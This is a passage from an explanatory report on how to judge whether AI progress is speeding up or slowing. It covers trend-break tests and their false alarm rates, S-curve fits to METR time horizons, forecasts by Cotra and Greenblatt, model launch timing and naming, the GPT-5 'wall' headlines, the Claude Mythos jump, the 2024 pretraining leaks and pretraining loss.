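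The daily versions keep a burst of launches in one month from counting for more than a quiet month. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions. Converting launches into daily values adds no new information, though, because seventeen models spread over four years are still seventeen measurements. Epoch AI therefore checked the daily versions by dropping whole blocks of days. The version with straight lines between records also ends at the latest record, so it leaves out any quiet spell since then, which makes it less useful for judging whether progress is slowing now.

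### How often the alarm is false

To find out how reliable the bent-line test is, Epoch AI ran it on simulated data with a known answer. In a typical set-up, 600 simulated models appear over ten years, and each is scored on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. Their true abilities rise at a constant pace until the start of 2027, when the pace doubles, while the benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. The scores include random errors. The test then estimates the abilities from the scores, picks out the frontier and fits the bent line.

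With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the test detected the doubling within two or three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it eightfold, from half the standard level to four times the standard level, made detection take about four times as long. Whether all the models sped up or only a quarter of them mattered less, and the size of the acceleration hardly mattered.

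Epoch AI then ran the test on data in which the pace never changed. The test still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The paper concludes that an alarm should prompt further investigation but not count as proof.

How much an alarm is worth depends on how often real changes happen. Assume that the pace has really changed in 10% of the cases where someone runs the test, and that the test detects 80% of the real changes. Neither figure comes from the simulation. Out of 1,000 tests, the results would be:

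| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pace really changed (100 cases) | 80 | 20 |
| Pace did not change (900 cases) | 342 | 558 |

Only 80 of the 422 alarms, or 19%, are correct. That share would be 39% at the lowest false positive rate in the simulation and 14% at the highest. Someone with good independent reason to expect a change, such as several companies adopting a new training method at once, might start with a 30% chance of a change instead of 10%, and then an alarm would be correct 47% of the time. In this example, getting no alarm is more informative than getting one, because it lowers the chance that the pace has changed from 10% to 3.5%.

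A second alarm from a different measure would help. If two tests with these properties made independent errors and both raised an alarm, the alarm would be right 33% of the time. But the ECI and METR's time horizons are not independent, because they rely on similar kinds of problems. Running the same test again a month later helps even less, because nearly all the data are the same and each extra run adds another chance of a false alarm.

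The simulation covered only speed-ups, so the false positive rate for slowdowns is unknown. A slowdown should also be harder to detect than a speed-up, because halving a slope of 15 points a year changes it by only 7.5, while doubling it changes it by 15, and the noise is the same in both cases.

### How long a halving takes to show

The error in a slope depends on the error in each score and on how widely the scores are spread in time:

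standard error of the slope = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here s is the error of a single score, tᵢ is the date of release i in years and t̄ is the average date. Assume one frontier release a month, starting on the day the pace changes, and an error of 2 points in each score. The table gives the standard error of the new slope and compares it with two possible changes, a halving from 15 points a year to 7.5 and a doubling to 30.

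| Months since the change | Releases | Standard error (points a year) | Halving, in standard errors | Doubling, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 13 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

Statisticians commonly ask for a difference of about two standard errors before they call a change real. After six months, an analyst who measured a slope of 7.5 would have an interval from about −2 to 17, which includes both no progress and the old pace of 15. After nine months, the analyst would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that the pace had halved. Waiting helps because there are more releases and they span a longer period. Doubling the wait from six months to twelve cuts the standard error by well over half.

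An error of 2 points is realistic, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points either way, a standard error of just under 2. One release a month is optimistic if only record-setters count, because 13 of them appeared in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, the error in the slope after a year would be a little over 2 points a year instead of 1.8. The calculation also treats the old slope as known exactly. The interval of 13 to 18 suggests that the old slope has an error of about 1.5 points a year. Including that error lowers the chance of detecting the halving at nine months from about 80% to about 70%, and the chance at twelve months is about 90%. Detecting a halving of the pace therefore takes most of a year, and detecting a milder slowdown takes longer. The doubling in the table would show in about half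 a year.

Nine months is longer than the two or three months in Epoch AI's simulation because the simulation used far more models and accepted far more false alarms. Someone who waits nine months and requires a difference of at least two standard errors will wrongly report a slowdown about 2.5% of the time when the trend hasn't changed. With the earlier assumptions, a 10% chance of a real change and an 80% chance of detecting it, a reported slowdown would then be real 78% of the time instead of 19%. Checking the chart every month and stopping at the first apparent slowdown would bring back much of the error.

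### An S-curve fitted to minutes

A slowdown may also be gradual. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which climbs almost exponentially at first, passes a turning point at half its final height and then flattens towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's time horizons fit such a curve. They used the 15 models that had set time-horizon records, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth were fragile, and they did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off.

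The S-curve missed the data by about 5 minutes on average, and METR's exponential by about 18 (the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors). Most of that advantage comes from fitting the time horizon in minutes instead of its logarithm. METR fits the logarithm, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10% error on GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes, counts far more than a 100% error on GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 36 seconds. In practice, the last six or seven models determine the curve's shape. They cover about a year, and most smooth curves, including the middle of an S-curve, look nearly straight over so short a period.

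An S-curve with its turning point on 6 June 2025 greatly underestimates GPT-4's horizon. The record-setting models on either side of that date were OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 91 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 110. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so the ceiling is between three and four hours. A curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes that also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 10 seconds. METR measured more than 5 minutes. The curve's estimate is too low by a factor of about 30, but in minutes the error is no bigger than a 4% error on GPT-5.

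Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are proportional to the estimates. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 67 to 271 minutes, about half to double the estimate. With errors of that size, the difference between a 5-minute miss and an 18-minute miss means very little. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each model's ability, based on its successes and failures, also give some support for using logarithms. Once rescaled, they almost matched METR's logarithmic time horizons.

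Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was unfair because the curves had minimised different kinds of error. In their table, a more flexible curve had eight times the squared error of METR's exponential. That curve combines two exponentials, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. With the reasoning part set to zero, it is the same as METR's exponential, so it could not have fit worse if both had minimised the same kind of error.

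METR's more general reason for not fitting S-curves is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. If h is the height of the S-curve and K its ceiling, the curve is below the matching exponential by the fraction h / K. The gap is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and reaches 50% only at the turning point. For a quantity that doubles every four months, a 50% gap is a delay of four months. Since the measurements may be wrong by a factor of two, an S-curve and an exponential are hard to tell apart until progress has passed the turning point.

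After that, the S-curve predicts a firm ceiling, which later models exceeded. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper did not include that model. That estimate was above the ceiling, although the lower end of METR's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, was not. Eleven days after the paper's date, Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval that started at 5.3 hours, so the whole interval was above the ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

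Ge and colleagues also offered a more careful model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. It put the turning point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. This model is harder to refute, because METR's old chart ended in May 2026 and a curve keeps rising for some time after its turning point. But neither METR's replacement suite nor the ECI has shown progress flattening since then, which is evidence against the model.

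The argument behind the fit still stands, even though its numbers failed. If each new technique follows its own S-curve, a series of them can look exponential overall, but growth continues only as long as new techniques arrive. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for a product of several S-curves whose turning points are evenly spaced. In that version, growth measured on a logarithmic scale can only slow down, because each S-curve contributes less as it nears its ceiling, so it could not have produced the speed-up of 2024. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer whether another technique as important as reasoning is on its way.

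### A forecast that lasted five weeks

Extrapolating a straight line can also mislead. On 14 January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. On 20 February, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and on 5 March Cotra withdrew the forecast.

Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of slope. Opus 4.5 came out 402 days before the end of 2026. Extending the trend from its horizon to that date gives 20 hours at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and 40 hours at the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days. Cotra knew the recent pace might be faster than the long-run trend, so she raised her estimate from somewhat under 20 hours to 24. If the 2024 break was real, the faster slope was the right one to extend, and her forecast was closer to the earlier, slower pace.

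Because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so noisy, she looked at the tasks themselves. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of it. She now guessed the horizon would be more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

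To reach 100 hours by the end of December, the time horizon would have to double about every three months from Opus 4.5's level. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, would give about 60 hours, well above the January forecast and well below the March guess. The comparison is rough because the two suites use different tasks. METR (2026) warned in January that different reasonable ways of extending its suite to longer tasks could give quite different trends.

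Cotra's January forecast for the ECI used the same method and came closer. She extended the recent pace of 15.5 points a year from a top score of 154 and predicted 169 for the end of 2026. By late 2026 the frontier had reached 174. The 5-point gap is two and a half times the error assumed for a single score, so measurement error alone probably does not explain it. It could come from a one-off jump, like the one in September 2024, or from a steeper slope. The two look the same on launch day, and based on the figures above, it takes about six months of further releases to tell a doubled slope from a jump.

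## Model launches: dates, names and expectations

It takes later releases to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend, and companies decide when to ship them. Companies also choose the names, and a name like GPT-5 affects how much people expect. GPT-5's launch in August 2025 persuaded much of the press that AI had hit a wall. In April 2026, a model from Anthropic looked like the start of a much faster trend.

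### What sets the date

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it had no real competitor and was already holding back a far stronger model. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, companies have released new models almost as soon as they finished training them, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Rivals now often launch models within days of each other. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. GPT-5 followed two days later.

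Cost matters too, because a company has to run a model for everyone who wants to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving this as a reason for GPT-5's design. Altman described a shortage of GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said OpenAI "could go make another giant model", but it would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. The company aimed instead for a smart model that was cheap to run.

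Safety testing takes up part of the launch schedule. METR, which tested GPT-5 before its release, estimates that one run of its task suite takes at least one to two weeks. A worrying result can delay a launch for much longer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at breaking into software. The public got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later, on 9 June. A few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards.

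Some launch dates follow the calendar. Google holds its developer conference, Google I/O, in May, and Epoch AI lists a new Gemini model released on the opening day in 2024, 2025 and 2026. None of the three set an ECI record. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which did set a record, the day before the 2024 conference. Chinese companies seem to time releases for the Lunar New Year. DeepSeek and Alibaba both released models in the nine days before the holiday in 2025, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba did so in the week before it in 2026.

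### What a version number means

A version number does not stand for any fixed amount of progress. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the second scored 4.3 points higher on the ECI. The step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with a new name and a great deal of publicity, was 2.9 points. (Either figure could be off by a few points.)

A higher version number does not necessarily mean that a model advances the frontier. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was released six weeks earlier. In May, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Both launches would have looked like progress to someone counting version numbers and like failures to someone expecting every release to set a record.

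### Why more launches look like faster progress

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship launches by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between launches shrank from 38 days to 8. Segreto attributes much of this to more companies launching models, but the gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic also roughly halved from 2024 to 2025.

| | All seven companies (days) | OpenAI (days) | Anthropic (days) | Anthropic's gain per launch at 14 points a year |
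|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 103 | 116 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52 | 55 | 2.1 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 8 | 35 | 29 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that Anthropic improves at the pace of the ECI frontier. By 2026 a typical launch would add about one point, which is less than the error in a single score. Each launch looks less impressive than the ones before it, even though the yearly pace has not changed. Segreto thinks part of the speed-up in launches can't be repeated, because it came from companies switching from one annual flagship to small updates.

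The number of flagship launches depends on which models qualify. Segreto counts no frontier language model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, while Epoch AI's list includes Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026 and a successor in July.

More frequent launches also make the best available model look better on average. Suppose a company's research advances steadily by 14 points a year and each launch releases the latest result. With a launch every 116 days, the newest product is 58 days old on average, so it trails the research by 2.2 points. With a launch every 29 days, it trails by about 0.6 points. If the company moves from the longer interval to the shorter one over a year, its best available model gains nearly 16 points that year while its research gains 14. A company that began to launch less often would seem to slow down for the same reason.

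Epoch AI's daily series avoids this by connecting records with straight lines. In the example, both release schedules then give the same line, because every launch-day score lies on it.

Gaps between records can mislead as badly as gaps between launches. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, tracked the gaps between record-setting models on one benchmark index. The average gap over the last five records fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. That rise could look like a slowdown, but on the ECI the same average fell from 48 days at the end of 2025 to 41 in June 2026.

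### Whether launches bunch by season

No public count of model launches is good enough to show a seasonal pattern. Epoch AI's list contains 122 models from 2024 and 2025, with 18 each in April and September, 12 in December and 4 in October. But six of September's 18 are different sizes of one Alibaba coding model, all dated 18 September 2024. October was quiet in both years, which may hint at a pattern, but two years are too few to establish one.

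Only 18 models led the ECI from GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, and none of them came out in January or July. But 18 launches spread at random over the year would, on average, leave two or three calendar months empty. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* covers far more models, with a peak of 59 in September 2026 compared with 13 in May, but it goes back only twelve months. Its figures are also inconsistent, because it reports an average of about 11 models a month while its monthly counts average 26.

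Without a known season, a quiet month is weak evidence of anything. The safest comparison is with the same company's earlier gaps.

### GPT-5 and the wall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Obsolete collected the headlines that followed. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", *The New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

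The name GPT-5 had set expectations for the model. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that GPT-3 was the first really useful model in the series and that GPT-4 could ace a bar exam and help people write software. Altman had raised expectations further by saying the new model scared him and was like having an adviser with a PhD in every subject. But since GPT-4, OpenAI had released most of its improvements under other names, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Obsolete argues that o3, which OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024, would have seemed more worthy of the name GPT-5.

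How big the step looked depended on the comparison:

| Earlier model | Release | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3.1 |

Most critics compared GPT-5 with the models in the bottom rows and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with a gap of almost three years. GPT-5's lead over o3-pro was about what two months of normal progress should bring. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 150.1 that day, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. (Epoch AI fixes the scale so that GPT-5 scores exactly 150, but that sets the units and does not force the model onto the line. The line itself includes later models, so nobody could have drawn it in August.)

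The *New Scientist* reporter did compare generations, but on saturated benchmarks. When Obsolete asked which ones he meant, he named two. One was MMLU, where GPT-4 had left little room for improvement. The other was HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-5's gain on HumanEval was much smaller than GPT-4's, yet it failed only a fifth as many problems as GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder coding test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 65%.

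OpenAI also botched the rollout. It withdrew its older models without warning and soon had to bring them back. GPT-5 was a group of models, including a fast one, one that reasons at length and a costlier Pro version. A router was supposed to pick the right one for each question, but it broke at launch, and users could not tell which model had answered them. Mowshowitz thinks many people judged GPT-5 by the fast model when the reasoning one was the real advance. Others missed GPT-4o's flattering manner. All of this shaped first impressions but has no bearing on the capability frontier.

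METR's measurements gave little support to the idea that progress had stalled. It measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the longest it had found for any model. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had lengthened GPT-3's horizon 36-fold and that GPT-5 had lengthened GPT-4's 25-fold, both consistent with the long-term trend. The second gain was smaller but took 29 months rather than 34, so the horizon doubled every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI also found very large gains in both generations on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. It chose those benchmarks by judgment, and for some of them it had to use later, better versions of GPT-4, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

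The comparison with o3 was less clear. By METR's original figures, the horizon grew from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 for GPT-5 in 113 days, a doubling every 204 days, which is slower than the trend since 2023. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and raised the figures to 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5. That gives a doubling every 137 days, close to the recent trend, so whether the two models show a slowdown depends on which figures are used. In August 2025, METR had interpreted the recent data in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) as a sign that progress might be outpacing the long-term trend.

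Some critics took GPT-5 as evidence that scaling, the practice of training larger models with more computing power, had failed. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5's computing power in the way they assumed, and called the model a refinement built for efficiency.

### A forecast that moved for other reasons

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more careful case for slower progress. Since the start of 2025, he had lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring a horizon of 8 hours by August, but it had not.

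He didn't think progress had stalled. By his estimate, the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically, though a one-off jump with o3 might explain the difference. He expected it to double about every 170 days over the next two years. For models to do month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, the doubling time would have to average 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He later explained that the update ["isn't mostly from GPT-5"](Redwood Research), whose launch had only prompted him to write it up.

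Greenblatt made better use of a disappointing launch. He had said in advance what fast progress would look like, and he compared eight months of results with that description. He still turned out to be too pessimistic. METR's November 2026 estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is closer to the pace he thought unlikely than to the one he forecast.

### What came after GPT-5

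The strongest evidence for a slowdown came on 13 November 2025, three months after the headlines, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. It scored 149.6 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-5. The record was still 150.3, below Epoch AI's band for new records on that date, which started at 151.2. Five days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1, and on 11 December GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1, 0.1 points above the trend line.

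Time horizons also kept growing. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes in November, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and METR called this an on-trend improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours 49 minutes. By Christmas, these results would have contradicted any claim made in August that progress had plateaued.

Two days after GPT-5 launched, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of doom had been wrong. Soon afterwards the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again. Obsolete presents this as a consequence of the false story of a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks the officials had already made up their minds and GPT-5 only gave them a new talking point. The order of events doesn't show which of them is right.

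### Cheaper models that set no records

Some launches bring the same ability at a lower price, which a chart of the frontier doesn't show. Obsolete puts the price of processing a million tokens at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5, an 11-fold drop in 29 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The price of GPT-4's level of ability fell even more, because GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5, scored 141 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

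Small models often catch up with recent records within months. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, scored 151.7 in December 2025. That beat the 150.3 of GPT-5 Pro, an expensive model that had held the record until November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. Similarly, GPT-5 mini, launched with GPT-5, outscored the best model of early April 2025.

Making models cheaper affects how widely people use AI, and it can explain a pause in progress among the most capable models. A company short of chips may spend a year cutting the cost of its models, as Altman described, and appear to have stopped improving them.

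Prices are also a noisy measure of progress. A company can cut a price to win customers without any technical gain, or keep it unchanged while its costs fall. A lower price per token may not mean a lower price per answer, because customers also pay for a reasoning model's intermediate steps. A model with tokens at a tenth of the price costs just as much per answer if it uses ten times as many.

### The Mythos jump

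Claude Mythos Preview raised alarm about a speedup in AI progress. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to a line rising 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic ran the bent-line test with the break at each of its three previous models. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the break was. The ratio was highest with the break at Opus 4.6. The line from there to Mythos Preview has only two models on it, 61 days apart, so an error of 2 points in each score would give its slope an error of about 17 points a year.

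The score was also less certain than usual, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a strong model well. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue. It attributed the gain to advances by its human researchers, but gave further details only to external reviewers, so the public could not check that explanation.

Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the new model trailed Mythos Preview on the company's own chart. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old line, within the usual error.

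Opus 4.7 was not an attempt to beat Mythos Preview, so it does not show that Mythos Preview's jump was an illusion. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model, and that Anthropic had probably also evaluated it after a longer delay than usual. If he is right, the jump was real but came from a one-time move to a bigger size. The two launches were also too close together for Opus 4.7 to show whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research.

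The public scores fit a one-time jump. Fable 5 came out twelve days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher, which would be about 144 points a year if extrapolated. But Opus 4.8 had been nearly 4 points below the industry's trend line and Fable 5 was half a point above it, so part of the apparent take-off was Anthropic overtaking its rivals. The Opus models kept their usual pace, gaining 6.6 points in the 24 weeks from Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5 in July, or about 14 a year.

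The frontier rose faster in the autumn, but Epoch AI also changed the ECI's statistical method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives Opus 4.7 a score of 157 and Opus 4.6 a score of 156, each about a point higher than in September. Some of the frontier's 5-point lead over the September trend line may therefore come from revised scores.

### How much one launch can show

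The 13 models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 typically landed about 1.2 points from the trend line, or one month of progress. GPT-5 Pro was the furthest off, at 2.2 points below the line, because of how it was dated. Epoch AI uses October 2025, when developers got access, but OpenAI had included the model in its August launch. With an August date, it would sit slightly above the line.

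If the pace of progress halved, a record-setting model launched two months later would score about 1.2 points below expectations, which is within the usual scatter. After six months the shortfall would be 3.5 points, larger than any miss so far. A single launch might therefore be enough to detect a slowdown that began six months earlier, provided the company was trying to set a record. A slowdown that began at the time of the launch would not affect that model's score.

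A strong launch is better evidence than a weak one. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt, which shows that the capability existed, whether or not the trend had changed. A weak launch shows only what one company chose to sell that day, and its competitors or its own unreleased models may already be ahead.

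## Reports that a training method has stopped working

A leak about a disappointing model can be accurate even when AI progress isn't slowing. Insiders who have used a company's next model know things that no public benchmark can measure yet, which can make a leak look like better evidence than a launch. In November 2024, insiders told reporters that OpenAI's next big model had disappointed, and many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. The insiders were largely right about the model, but the best AI systems were improving faster than they had been a year earlier.

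### Several ways to improve a model

A developer can make a model more capable by pretraining it on more text with more computing power, giving it more reinforcement learning, or letting it do more computation on each answer. Pretraining produces a base model, which the other methods build on. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes most of OpenAI's products as modifications of a few base models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. One base model can therefore become several products with very different abilities.

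Pretraining has always brought diminishing returns. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI set out its "scaling laws", observed regularities that link a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by a tenth. Three increases take it from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. The third increase needs a hundred times as much extra computing power as the first and reduces the error by slightly less. A company can therefore find each new model more expensive and less impressive even while the law holds exactly. The law would break down only if a tenfold increase in computing power stopped cutting the error by a tenth.

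Capability can keep rising after one training method slows if another takes over. Suppose pretraining adds 10 points a year to a company's best model and then slows to 2, while reinforcement learning goes from adding nothing to adding 12. Total progress rises from 10 points a year to 14, yet someone on the pretraining team could truthfully tell a reporter that gains from pretraining had collapsed.

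Something like this happened in 2024. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months. Nobody can say exactly how much each method contributed.

### November 2024

People had predicted a wall before. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that GPT technology seemed to have reached a plateau.

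The reports of November 2024 carried more weight because they came from people inside the companies. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, a newsletter article from that week, quotes the main ones:

- The Information reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was then developing. Sam Altman had told staff in May that it would probably be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had used or tested it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One thought it might be no better at coding.
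- Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own lab, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.
- Bloomberg confirmed that Orion had fallen short of expectations. It added that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was also below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped.

The usual explanation was a shortage of good new text. Companies had already collected most of what was easy to find on the web, and text written by AI models had not yet made up for the shortage.

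None of these reports was about AI progress as a whole. The Reuters story also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on o1, a reasoning model that does more computation on each answer. Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1 in September. Platformer used the word "wall" in its headline, but the article warned that readers could easily misinterpret the reports and said that AI development seemed to be accelerating.

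On 20 December, just over five weeks after Bloomberg's story, OpenAI announced o3. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and 87.5% with much more computation. At that point, outsiders had only OpenAI's demonstration and a few selected test results. eregis (2024), in *Thoughts on OpenAI o3*, couldn't find an official announcement like the one for GPT-4.

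Better evidence arrived in the spring. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set an ECI record of 144.6 at the end of March, and o3 raised it to 147.1 in April. The record in September 2024 was 136.6, so it rose about 10 points in seven months, or nearly 18 a year. Epoch AI also dates a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizons to October 2024, the month before the reports. Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began while people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

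### How much weight a leak can bear

Employees judge a new model against what they had hoped for. Orion could be a real advance and still disappoint people whom Altman had told to expect a big one. Readers don't know how high those hopes were, so they can't tell from the disappointment how much the model improved.

Employees also know their own project best. A researcher on the pretraining team could describe Orion accurately without knowing how fast the reasoning team was moving. Confirmation by another newspaper adds less than it seems to if both papers spoke to the same people. Bloomberg's report that Google and Anthropic also seemed to be struggling with larger models was more valuable because it concerned other companies.

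Reports that a training method has stopped working are evidence of a general plateau only to the extent that they are more likely in a plateau than in a change of method. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a general plateau at 10%. Reports of a disappointing big model might have a 90% chance of appearing in a plateau and a 40% chance otherwise, because pretraining gets harder anyway. The reports then raise the chance of a plateau from 10% to 20%. If another method is already bringing large gains, and this is four times as likely without a plateau as with one, the chance falls to about 6%, lower than before the leaks. These inputs are guesses, but they show why readers should have given more weight to o1, which was already public, than to the unreleased Orion.

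Denials from company leaders are weaker evidence still. Altman posted "There is no wall" on X, but he would presumably have said so whether or not progress had slowed. He seemed to be disputing what people had inferred from the reports, not the reports themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast that scaling would probably continue, when his company was reportedly raising billions of dollars. Platformer gave his remark some credit because many people at Anthropic worry about rapid progress and might have welcomed a slowdown. Both men turned out to be right, but their statements alone were little reason to believe them.

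### What pretraining loss measures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the figures that outsiders had lacked in 2024. Both companies released their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the calculation uses only the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for each token in the test text and averaging gives the loss:

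loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

The loss is the average of −ln pᵢ over N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.92. A lower loss is better. AI researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

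*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's post, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the right token of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks, because a test text doesn't run out of hard questions in a year or two. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it can't fall to zero, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted with certainty, and its lowest possible value is unknown. Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team relied on loss as a core measure because slight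 improvements can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model can do.

Loss doesn't register reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, since developers measure it on the base model. It therefore covers one of the three methods.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

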